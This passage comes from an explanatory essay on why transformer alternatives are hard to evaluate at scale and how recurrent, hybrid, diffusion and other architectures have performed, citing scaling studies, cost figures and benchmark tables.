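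| 10^23 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 7% worse | $220,000 |
| 10^25 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 2% worse | $22 million |
| 10^27 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 2% better | $2.2 billion |

The costs come from a formula that Denain and Wu (2026) use in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The formula divides the number of operations by the number a chip can perform in an hour, then multiplies by the hourly price of renting the chip. The table assumes NVIDIA H800 chips that run at a quarter of their top speed and rent for $2 an hour.

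The curves cross where C^0.01 = 1.2, so C is 1.2^100, about 8×10^7. A run of that size would take about 8×10^25 operations and cost about $190 million. But the crossing point depends on the gap between the two exponents, which is only 0.01. If the true gap were 0.015, the curves would cross near 2×10^23 operations, and the run would cost about $430,000. If it were 0.005, they would cross near 7×10^33 operations, and the run would cost more than a hundred times the world's yearly economic output.

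A small measurement mistake can move the estimate that far. Suppose the lab estimates the gap only from runs at 10^19 and 10^21. Between those sizes, the newcomer's error falls from 1.17 times the incumbent's to 1.12 times. If the lab mismeasures one of these ratios by 2.3%, its estimate of the gap shifts by ln(1.023)/ln(100), or about 0.005. The range above assumes the lab knows the errors at 10^18 exactly. If it instead knew the 12% difference at 10^21 exactly, the crossing could still lie anywhere from 2×10^24 to 7×10^30.

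Extrapolation has misled experts even about the transformer. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan used small runs to work out how to divide computing between a larger model and more data, and their rule favored larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), later work traced the mistake to the small size of the models, a miscount of their parameters and an unsuitable warm-up period at the start of training. The two rules gave similar results within the range Kaplan's team had tested but diverged beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at typical 2023 budgets, switching to the newer rule was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much computing.

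### Rankings that changed with scale

Researchers have proposed many improvements to the transformer, but most don't improve results when someone else tries them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 of them with the same code and training method and found that many brought no improvement. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, put the number that clearly helped at about five. The 2021 comparison used models of about 220 million parameters, so it couldn't show whether some of the failed modifications would have improved larger models.

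For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best-performing architecture changed with model size. One of the ten was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had designed. The table compares its scores with the standard transformer's on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

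| Size | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer had more parameters at the two smallest sizes, which may explain its narrow lead there. But it also had more parameters at the "large" size, where it did worse, so the reversal is probably real.

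Here the new design did well at small scale and fell behind at larger scale, the opposite of the invented example. Tay and colleagues found that the standard transformer improved fastest with scale, although it wasn't the best design at every size. Small tests can therefore make a weak alternative look promising, as well as make a strong one look weak. A lab that has seen many designs do well in small tests and then fall behind has some reason to distrust the next promising result.

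The transformer's own history is closer to the invented example, though it was ahead of its predecessor even in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues measure such differences as a compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If an old method uses computing C, the new one matches it with C/f(C). Multiplying a lab's actual computing by this gain gives its effective compute. In the invented example,

f(C) = 0.048·C^(1/6)

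At 10^21 operations the gain is 0.15, so the newcomer needs 6.6 times as much computing as the incumbent to reach the same error. At 10^27 the gain is 1.5, so it needs only about two-thirds as much. Its relative efficiency therefore depends on how much computing a lab uses.

To see whether real gains grow in this way, Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent model common before 2017, using small models of at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to bring the reducible error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 operations gives a factor of 352, even for a transformer without later refinements.

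They also took a modern transformer and reversed four refinements introduced after 2017, including changes to how the model tracks word order. The older version was less efficient, but its error fell with scale at almost the same rate. So the refinements helped about as much at every size tested, while the move to transformers helped more as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that matter more in larger runs, the move to transformers and the corrected rule for dividing computing between model size and training data.

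The exact figures are uncertain because they come from extending curves for tiny models by several orders of magnitude, a practice that Gundlach and colleagues themselves question. The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning. But when they made the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. They conclude that an important new method may look modest in small tests, and that some methods could even hurt small models but help large ones.

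*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because computing budgets were growing. If so, the pattern partly reflects what researchers were looking for, and with a fixed budget they might have found more methods that help small models.

### Chips, software and skill that suit the transformer

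A test can also mislead because one approach has had years of hardware and software support. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery", from the paper's title, *The Hardware Lottery*, for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it fits the hardware and software of its day, even though it may be no better than its rivals. Hooker warns that as chips become more specialized, ideas that don't fit them become harder to pursue.

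Attention shows how much specialized software can matter. Comparing every token with every other in a text of 8,192 tokens produces a table of 67 million scores, and a large model makes many such tables in each layer. Ordinary code wrote each table to the chip's main memory and read it back, so the arithmetic units spent much of their time waiting. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues released FlashAttention, which works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory next to those units. For each token, it keeps running sums of exp(score) × value and of exp(score), then divides the first by the second. This gives the same result without storing the whole table.

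Engineers have kept improving this code for each generation of chips. On NVIDIA's H100, the second version of FlashAttention reached only about 35% of the chip's top speed, while the third, released in 2024, reached up to 75%. A new architecture starts without this work. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so a comparison that counts only operations leaves out this advantage. Suppose a new architecture needs 20% fewer operations than a transformer, but its code reaches 20% of the chip's top speed and the transformer's reaches 40%. The new architecture would take 60% more chip time.

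This barrier is lower than it was when Hooker wrote. Triton, a programming language that OpenAI released in 2021, makes it easier to write fast code for graphics chips, and open-source libraries now provide such code for many recurrent and linear-attention models. Coding agents can write some of it too. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says the industry might neglect text diffusion because existing hardware suits transformers. Google has since shown with DiffusionGemma that text diffusion can run fast on the same hardware.

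DiffusionGemma had an advantage over many ideas because it reuses a transformer, so it spends most of its time on the large matrix multiplications that these chips do best. Other designs can benefit from the same chips if researchers can rewrite their main calculations in that form. Designs that need many small, irregular steps, or steps that must happen one after another, are still at a serious disadvantage. Better software helps them only up to a point, and a new chip takes years to design and needs customers who already believe in the idea.

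Transformers also have a less visible advantage in tuning. Every training run depends on settings such as how far to shift the weights at each step, and engineers have spent years finding good ones for transformers. Suppose the final error varies across reasonable combinations of settings with a standard deviation of about 2%, and each team keeps its best result. A team that has tried 100 combinations will on average beat one that has tried three by about 3.3%, even if their architectures are equally good. That is more than the newcomer's true lead at 10^27 operations in the invented example.

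Using identical settings for both designs is unfair to the new one, because those settings were chosen for a transformer. Tuning each design separately is fairer, but it takes much more computing, and a critic can still say that the new design needed more tuning. Gundlach and colleagues mention SGD, an older training algorithm that experts long considered unsuitable for transformers. Later research found settings that made it perform nearly as well as the standard algorithm.

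Even a well-equipped team can tune a design poorly and wrongly conclude that the design is bad. In the 2022 comparison, the largest Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model with 29.6 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a version with 3.9 billion. Tay and colleagues warn in a footnote that they had scaled it badly and that readers shouldn't judge the design by this result. Google now builds its flagship Gemini models as mixtures of experts.

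### What a decisive test costs

The most expensive training run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's chart of Epoch AI estimates in *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. These figures cover only the run that produced the finished model, not the earlier experiments, which cost far more in total.

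Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI, estimate how three companies divided their spending on computing for research and development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, and 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai, which spent $216 million over a year, and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax, which spent $141 million. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because much of it depends on a guess about one video model. The remaining 77% to 90% is an upper limit on the share spent on experiments, since it also paid for synthetic training data and for models the companies never released.

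These budgets have grown quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

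A $400 million test of a new architecture would therefore take less than 1% of OpenAI's computing budget for the year. It would cost almost three times what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year, and hardly any university could afford it. The few companies that can easily afford such a test have the most invested in the transformer. They may hesitate because they could use the same chips to train their next product or serve customers.

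Other organizations could in principle rent enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. A cloud company, a government or a very well-funded startup could pay for one large run, but it would also need engineers who know how to do one.

Small experiments have become much cheaper. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reported in January 2026 that he could train a model slightly better than GPT-2 for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). A student can now test an architecture at the scale of a 2019 frontier model. But labs have learned to distrust results at that scale, and frontier training runs have grown faster than small experiments have become cheaper.

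Even a full-scale run might be decisive only if the new architecture clearly beats the best transformer. If it loses, the approach may be wrong or the team may have implemented it badly. The loss would lower the lab's confidence in the approach without ruling it out, so the lab could spend $400 million and still not have a definite answer.

A lab can get much of the information for less money by testing at progressively larger scales. In the invented example, runs from 10^19 to 10^25 operations would cover a millionfold range. A 2.3% error in one ratio would then shift the gap between the exponents by less than 0.002, and the range of possible crossing points would shrink from more than ten orders of magnitude to fewer than three. The largest run in each series would cost about $22 million, which a frontier lab, and perhaps a startup, could afford. But the new approach would still have performed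 worse at every size tested, so the lab would have to justify further spending by the fact that the deficit had shrunk from 17% to 2%.

### Why firms prefer ideas they can evaluate

Drug companies face a similar choice between familiar projects and unfamiliar ones that could teach them more. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) compared the molecular structures of drug candidates to measure how novel each one was when it appeared. The paper then added up the revenue earned by each candidate's successors, meaning later candidates that resembled it but did not resemble any earlier drug.

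Novel candidates were less likely to reach the market, but their successors earned more. Most of that revenue came from successors to candidates that had failed. In the late 1970s, for example, the Japanese company Sankyo developed compactin, the first statin tested in animals. It lowered cholesterol, but Sankyo dropped it because of adverse effects. Merck developed a chemically similar drug, lovastatin, which in 1987 became the first approved statin. Other companies followed, including Pfizer with Lipitor.

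Frankel and colleagues explain the difference with a model of drug development. In the model, a firm can partly predict whether an incremental drug will succeed, because the drug builds on science established when somebody paid to try something similar. The firm has no such signal for a novel drug. Developing a novel drug provides information about related drugs, whether or not it works, and rivals can use that information too.

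A hypothetical example shows how this can discourage a firm from pursuing novel projects. Suppose a successful project earns $100 million and every project costs $35 million. Half of all projects have a 70% chance of success and the rest have a 10% chance, so the average is 40%. The firm can't tell which kind a novel project is, so developing one is worth $40 million − $35 million = $5 million on average. It can tell with incremental projects, so it develops only those with a 70% chance. Each of these is worth $70 million − $35 million = $35 million on average, which makes the average over all incremental projects, including those it doesn't develop, $17.5 million.

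The novel project also makes later ones easier to evaluate. If it leads to two related projects, each rises in value from $5 million to $17.5 million, which adds $25 million. The novel project is then worth $30 million to society, compared with $17.5 million for an incremental one. But if rivals get more than half of the extra $25 million by doing the follow-up projects, the firm that went first would do better with the incremental project.

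The drug data suggest that real firms hold novel projects to a higher standard. Frankel and colleagues found that, among candidates for the same disease in the same year, firms were less likely to take the more novel ones into human trials, and the novel drugs that won approval earned more. If firms put enough weight on learning, they would instead develop novel drugs even when they expected somewhat lower sales. Firms were especially selective where rivals were more active, where drugs tended to produce fewer successors, and where the firm put less value on future income. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that other factors could also explain these patterns.

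A lab considering replacing the transformer is in much the same position. It can predict the value of a larger transformer quite well, while a large run with a new architecture would mainly help it predict the results of the next such run. But drug companies publish much of what they learn through patents, papers and required filings, while AI labs can keep a failed run secret. They then keep more of the benefit of what they learned, and everyone else goes without it. A success would be harder to keep to themselves, given how quickly rivals reproduced OpenAI's o1.

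### How well small tests work

Labs seem to use small tests to choose most changes to their models. Today's transformers differ from the 2017 original in how they track word order, keep internal values in a workable range and divide work among subnetworks called experts. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing. Labs would hardly spend so much on small tests if the tests were useless, and their large runs would fail more often.

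A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues at Tencent supports this defense. They tested 19 newer modifications to the transformer in models with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained every version on the same data with the same settings and scored it on 12 sets of language questions. With so many comparisons, there was about a 62% chance that at least one useless change would pass the usual statistical test by luck. After they corrected for this, only two modifications still showed a clear improvement.

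They then repeated some of the tests with 3 billion parameters. All seven promising modifications that finished training still beat the unmodified model, and two that had done badly did badly again. All seven comparisons relied on a single run of the unmodified model, but the smallest improvement was more than four times the usual variation between runs at 1.2 billion parameters. However, the smaller tests did not predict which of the seven would help most. The best at the smaller size came sixth at the larger one, and the new leader had not been a statistically clear improvement before.

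HybridNorm, one of the two modifications that had passed the strict test, nevertheless broke down during training in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Prediction error, the usual measure of progress, also sometimes failed to reflect serious harm. One replacement for the standard attention formula raised the error by only 2.4% but lowered the average score by 16 percentage points. A lab that compared only the scaling curves for error would have thought the two versions nearly equal.

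In March 2026, researchers at Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, published a method that lets each layer of a transformer draw selectively on the results of all earlier layers, and reported benefits in a large mixture-of-experts model. When Zhao and colleagues tested a variant of the method, it lowered scores by six to seven points at both model sizes. The method may help only in much larger models, it may need different settings, or the variant may have lost something important. Deciding between these explanations would take another large run.

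Small tests are therefore easiest to defend for judging components. Gundlach and colleagues found that refinements to the transformer had about the same value at every size they tried, so a small experiment can measure them. But the gains they found that grew with scale came from a change of architecture. Zhao and colleagues left out alternatives to the transformer, and the step from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters is small compared with the remaining gap to a frontier model.

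Labs can't tell from their record of successful changes which good ideas they missed. They adopt components that did well in small models, so they would never have tested at large scale an idea that hurts small models but helps large ones. Nobody knows how many such ideas there are. To look for them, a lab would have to fund larger tests of designs that had done worse than the existing one in every smaller test. It would also need a rule for when to stop, since most designs that do worse in small models probably do worse in large ones too.

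## What happened when other sequence architectures were scaled up

A transformer's attention needs more memory with every token it processes, and most alternative architectures are designed to fix this. Recurrent models use a fixed amount of memory, and several companies have now trained them on trillions of tokens. Purely recurrent models still have trouble recalling exact details from long texts. Hybrid models, which keep a few attention layers, mostly avoid that problem, and the largest of them performs nearly as well as the best closed models.

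### The growing memory of attention

When a transformer writes a new token, it compares the current query with the keys of all the earlier tokens. Recomputing those keys and their values at every step would waste a lot of time, so the program stores them in a key-value cache. Each layer adds several keys and values per token, one pair for each of its key-value heads, which work side by side. For a model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token adds

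2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes

The first 2 accounts for the cache holding both a key and a value. A million tokens therefore need about 262 GB, more than three times the memory of an NVIDIA H100 chip, and every user's text needs its own cache. The chip also has to read the whole cache for each token it writes, which slows generation.

If only one layer in four keeps attention, the cache shrinks to about 66 GB. The other 48 layers can be recurrent. If each of those holds 32 tables of 128 by 128 numbers, the tables take up about 50 MB in total, however long the text is.

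### How a recurrent layer remembers

Linear attention is the simplest modern recurrent layer. It computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each token, as ordinary attention does, but adds each key-value pair to a single table S:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

The term kₜvₜᵀ is a table of each key entry multiplied by each value entry. The output oₜ is the sum of all the values so far, each multiplied by the match q·k between the current query and that value's key. Ordinary attention also applies an exponential to each match, so it must keep the keys separate. Because the updates here are simple sums, a program can process chunks of a training text mostly in parallel, which was not possible with older recurrent models such as the LSTM.

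The drawback is that entries interfere with each other. Suppose each key has two numbers, and the layer stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The table is now (5, 0) + (6, 8) = (11, 8). Looking up the first key returns 11 instead of 5 because the two keys overlap. Keys at right angles would not interfere, but at most 128 keys of width 128 can all be at right angles to each other.

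Later designs manage the table better. Mamba-2 multiplies the old table by a number between 0 and 1 before each addition, so that old entries fade, and it chooses that number afresh for every token. The delta rule looks up what the table already returns for the new key and adds only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

Here βₜ sets how strongly the layer corrects itself. In the example, with β = 1, the table already returns 3 for the second key, so the layer adds 7 instead of 10. The second key then returns 10, and the first returns 9.2, which is closer to the correct value of 5 than the earlier 11 but still far off. Gated DeltaNet combines fading with the delta rule. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention gives each dimension of the key its own rate of fading, so the layer can preserve some features while it forgets others.

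### Why exact recall is hard

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed-size memory limits how much text a model can copy reliably. A memory of b bits has at most 2^b states, and there are D^L possible texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of D. If all those texts are equally likely, the chance of a perfect copy is below 2^b/D^L. Once the memory is full, each further token divides this bound by D. A transformer is not bound by this limit because its cache grows with the text. It can copy by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and repeating what came next.

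This limit is often far from being reached in practice. A memory of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each could in principle hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. But a recurrent model has to learn to use its memory that well, which Jelassi and colleagues found was difficult. When they trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, the best recurrent model needed 100 times as many examples as the transformers. Recurrent models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens dropped to zero accuracy almost as soon as the test strings got longer than that.

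They also gave pretrained models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries in the list, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting ordinary text than transformers of the same size, so prediction error did not reveal the problem.

The order of the prompt made a large difference. In a related test, when the researchers put the search term before the text, the recurrent models worked perfectly even on texts longer than those in training, because they could ignore everything that didn't match. Recurrent models are at a disadvantage when the question comes after the document, as it often does when people use a chatbot.

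### Mamba and RWKV meet a fair test

RWKV, an open-source project, and Mamba, by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, revived interest in recurrent language models in 2023. Both replaced attention completely. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), these early models stayed below 15 billion parameters and never showed strong results on long natural texts. Mamba had matched transformers at up to 2.8 billion parameters, which left open whether it would do so at larger sizes.

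An early NVIDIA study, *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon et al., 2024), compared a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters and trained on the same data with the same settings. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while the transformer scored 46 and random guessing would score 25. When the researchers scored the models by the probability they assigned to the full text of each answer, without showing them the options, the scores were 38 and 39. Mamba-2 had apparently learned the same facts but had trouble linking an answer to its letter.

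Longer training nearly closed that gap. The table shows scores after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, including those of a hybrid model with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 layers that process each token separately.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, after five example questions | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage | 53.4 | 51.9 | 58.7 |
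| Average of 12 tests | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |

Longer training did not fix the phone-book problem. Mamba-2 began to make mistakes once the list passed about 500 tokens, while the transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the longest text it was trained on. Mamba-2's wrong answers often had several digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". Two years later, *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) was still investigating why such lookups fail in NVIDIA's Mamba-2 model and in Codestral Mamba, a coding model from the French company Mistral.

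The hybrid solved this problem with just four attention layers. A version that NVIDIA adapted to long texts found every number in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. The hybrid also beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, and NVIDIA predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast when given a long input. But it struggled with some questions that required several documents to answer.

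A lab could easily have stopped this experiment too soon, because the hybrid trailed the transformer on MMLU until both had trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens, and then moved ahead.

### Larger hybrids

NVIDIA used this design in its 2025 Nemotron-H models, the largest of which had 56 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. The company reported that the models were about as accurate as open-weight transformers of similar size and up to three times as fast. Those transformers came from other companies and had different training data, so this was a weaker test of the architecture than the 2024 comparison.

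Alibaba followed with Qwen3-Next in September 2025. According to Qwen, the Alibaba group that develops it, the model has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It has 48 layers, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. On certain tests it matched an Alibaba model with 235 billion parameters. *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it performed about as well as dense models with 32 billion parameters while using less than 10% of the training compute, and ran more than ten times as fast on texts of over 32,000 tokens.

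The training figure is weak evidence about recurrent layers. A model that uses 3 billion parameters per token instead of 32 billion needs about 9% of the arithmetic anyway, so the mixture-of-experts design could account for the whole saving. Alibaba also changed several other things. The speed on long texts is better evidence for the hybrid design, because the cache slows the model most on those texts.

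Moonshot separated these effects more carefully by training a hybrid model and a full-attention version of it on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Kimi Linear*). The hybrid has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every full-attention layer. The first three rows of the table show scores straight after pretraining, and the others show results from tests with texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

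| Test | Full attention | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlus, programming | 59.5 | 60.2 |
| RULER, finding and tracking details | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| Frames, combining facts from several documents | 60.5 | 58.8 |
| Average of the long-text tests | 52.2 | 54.5 |

The hybrid also cut the size of the cache by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Moonshot later released a version it had trained on 5.7 trillion tokens.

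In Moonshot's smaller tests, a model that mixed recurrent and attention layers was more accurate than one with full attention. *Kimi Linear* compares models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction error, so lower is better. Perplexity was 5.77 with attention in every layer, 5.65 with three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and 5.82 with fifteen. The two kinds of layer seem to complement each other, though the best mixture improved perplexity by only about 2%.

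### MiniMax goes back to full attention

On October 30, 2025, the day Moonshot posted its paper, the Chinese company MiniMax published an article explaining why it had just made the opposite choice. Its earlier Text-01 model combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, while its new M2 used only full attention. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* gives the size of the flagship M2 as 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active.

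The main reason was quality. MiniMax (2025) reports that its hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, and that experiments with small models had confirmed this. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several pieces of information. Engineers built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but they didn't know whether the test would remain reliable for even larger models, or what other weaknesses it missed.

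The other reasons were practical. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but many designs left the chips idle while data loaded, and they were harmed more by rounding errors than full attention was. Companies also save money by storing the cache for text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions. An attention cache can be cut off at any token, but a recurrent memory blends all the earlier tokens together, so the program has to save copies of it at chosen points.

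MiniMax didn't publish scores for the comparison, so outsiders can't tell how large the deficit was. Results from two other models provide some evidence of such a deficit. NVIDIA's hybrid had trouble with questions about several documents, and Kimi Linear trailed full attention on Frames, which tests a similar skill, but led on most other long-text tests.

Differences in implementation may also explain the difference between the two companies. MiniMax's earlier hybrid had seven linear layers for each attention layer, and Lightning Attention has no correction step like the delta rule. In Moonshot's experiments, a seven-to-one ratio gave higher perplexity than three-to-one, and Mamba-2, which also lacks the correction step, failed all three small tests of memory. MiniMax may therefore have found a flaw in its own hybrid that Moonshot's design partly fixed.

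MiniMax had not claimed that efficient attention was a dead end, as tscholak (2025), whose team was building hybrids, pointed out in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, but many readers took the article as proof that it was. The company had written that it was still working on efficient attention and expected it to become more useful as texts got longer. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported that M3 would move away from full attention again, this time to sparse attention, in which each token reads only some of the earlier ones.

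### A hybrid near the frontier

The strongest published result for any alternative to the standard transformer comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and can take in a million tokens. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. It has 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 attention layers.

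*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that K3 scored 57.1 on the research company Artificial Analysis's index of many tests, compared with 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59.9 for Claude Fable 5. The next-best open-weight model scored 51.1. K3 therefore showed that a model with mostly recurrent layers can compete near the frontier. Moonshot also addressed some of MiniMax's practical worries. Kimi (2026), the Moonshot brand that sells the model, reports that it adapted the stored-cache technique to recurrent layers and that more than 90% of the input in coding work now comes from the cache.

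The recurrent layers' contribution to K3's abilities is harder to determine because K3, unlike Kimi Linear, has no full-attention twin for comparison. Moonshot estimates that K3 gained about 2.5 times as much from its training compute as the earlier Kimi K2 did, but that figure reflects the combined effect of the new layers, a sparser mixture of experts, better data and a method that lets each layer draw on earlier ones.

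In November 2026 Moonshot changed the attention layers instead. Raschka reports that K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 recurrent layers but uses sparse attention in the other 24, where each query reads at most 2,048 earlier tokens, or about one in 500 when the context is a million tokens. A small learned component chooses which tokens each query reads. Every earlier token remains available to later queries, so the method reduces reading much more than storage.

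Studies of what each type of layer does suggest that hybrids still need attention. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers are good at storing knowledge and at skills that need only very short spans of text, but that attention is needed to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. Linear layers learn such recall so much more slowly that longer training probably won't close the gap. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that both types contribute to a single lookup, with linear layers helping to build the query and attention layers using it to retrieve the information.

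### Writing many tokens at once

Text diffusion, the method behind DiffusionGemma, addresses a different inefficiency in ordinary language models, which have to run once for every token they write. In a common version of the training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to predict them from the tokens on both sides. To write, the model starts with a block of hidden tokens, predicts all of them, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence scores and predicts the rest again.

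A diffusion model that generates a block of 256 tokens in 16 passes runs 16 times, while an autoregressive model, which generates one token at a time, runs 256 times. Each diffusion pass processes all 256 positions, so the diffusion model does about 16 times as much arithmetic in total. It can still be faster for a single user, because the autoregressive model spends most of its time fetching weights from memory while the arithmetic units sit idle. A busy server can use those idle units by handling many users at once, which reduces diffusion's advantage.

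Fewer passes also mean more mistakes. If a sentence could equally well mention New York or Los Angeles, a model that picks both words independently in the same pass will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. It can avoid this by choosing one word first, but that takes another pass.

The startup Inception released the first commercial diffusion language models, its Mercury coding models, in early 2025. It reported up to about 1,100 tokens per second on an H100. Google DeepMind showed an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, that May. In Google's own comparison, Gemini Diffusion scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small ordinary model, on one programming test (30.9% to 28.5%) but much lower on a test of graduate-level science (40.4% to 56.5%). Google's DiffusionGemma, from 2026, is a more practical product that runs about as fast as Mercury, and anyone can download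 it.

These results are about speed, and none of these models has come close to the best ordinary models in general ability. Mercury, like DiffusionGemma, uses a transformer to make its predictions, so it still depends on attention.

### Pathway's Dragon Hatchling

The startup Pathway wants to replace both attention and written reasoning. In an interview in *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argues that transformers are poorly suited to learning from experience and that reasoning shouldn't have to happen in words. The company's Dragon Hatchling architecture (BDH) combines linear attention with a very large set of artificial neurons, only a few of which are active at a time. In Pathway's first paper, published in 2025, versions with up to a billion parameters performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers.

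The latest version, which Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe, solves puzzles from a few examples. It first reads the examples D one at a time and updates its memory S, then works on the new puzzle by repeatedly revising an internal state H:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

The model turns only the final state into an answer, so it never writes out its reasoning. Pathway keeps the exact functions U and F secret.

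Pathway's model, with 150 million parameters, solved 29.5% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a set of colored-grid problems in which each puzzle has its own rule. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds and cost $0.0007 on a chip that rents for $3 an hour. GPT-5.6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, scored 34.2% and cost roughly 11 times as much after a price cut. Co-authors from outside Pathway reproduced the 29.5% score without access to the model's weights.

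This comparison overstates BDH-CQ's advantage. Pathway trained it specifically on puzzles like these, while Luna is a general assistant, and the rental cost of a chip leaves out expenses that OpenAI's price has to cover. BDH-CQ's puzzle-solving is also limited. When Engdahl and colleagues gave the model examples of sorting two to four bars by length, it could usually sort five, but it got only 8 of 24 answers right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. BDH-CQ shows that a small recurrent system can do one kind of reasoning very cheaply, but it is not yet evidence about language, programming or other work that frontier models do.

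### Overtaken or absorbed

No other architecture has looked likely to overtake the transformer suddenly. Hybrids came closest, but they took two years to grow from an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters to K3 with 2.8 trillion, and developers published models at several sizes in between. Competitors had plenty of warning and could copy the parts that worked. Raschka notes that GLM-5.3-Flash, from Z.ai, also uses Kimi Delta Attention. Developers may not even need to start from scratch, since *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) studies how to convert a trained transformer into a hybrid by choosing which layers keep full attention.

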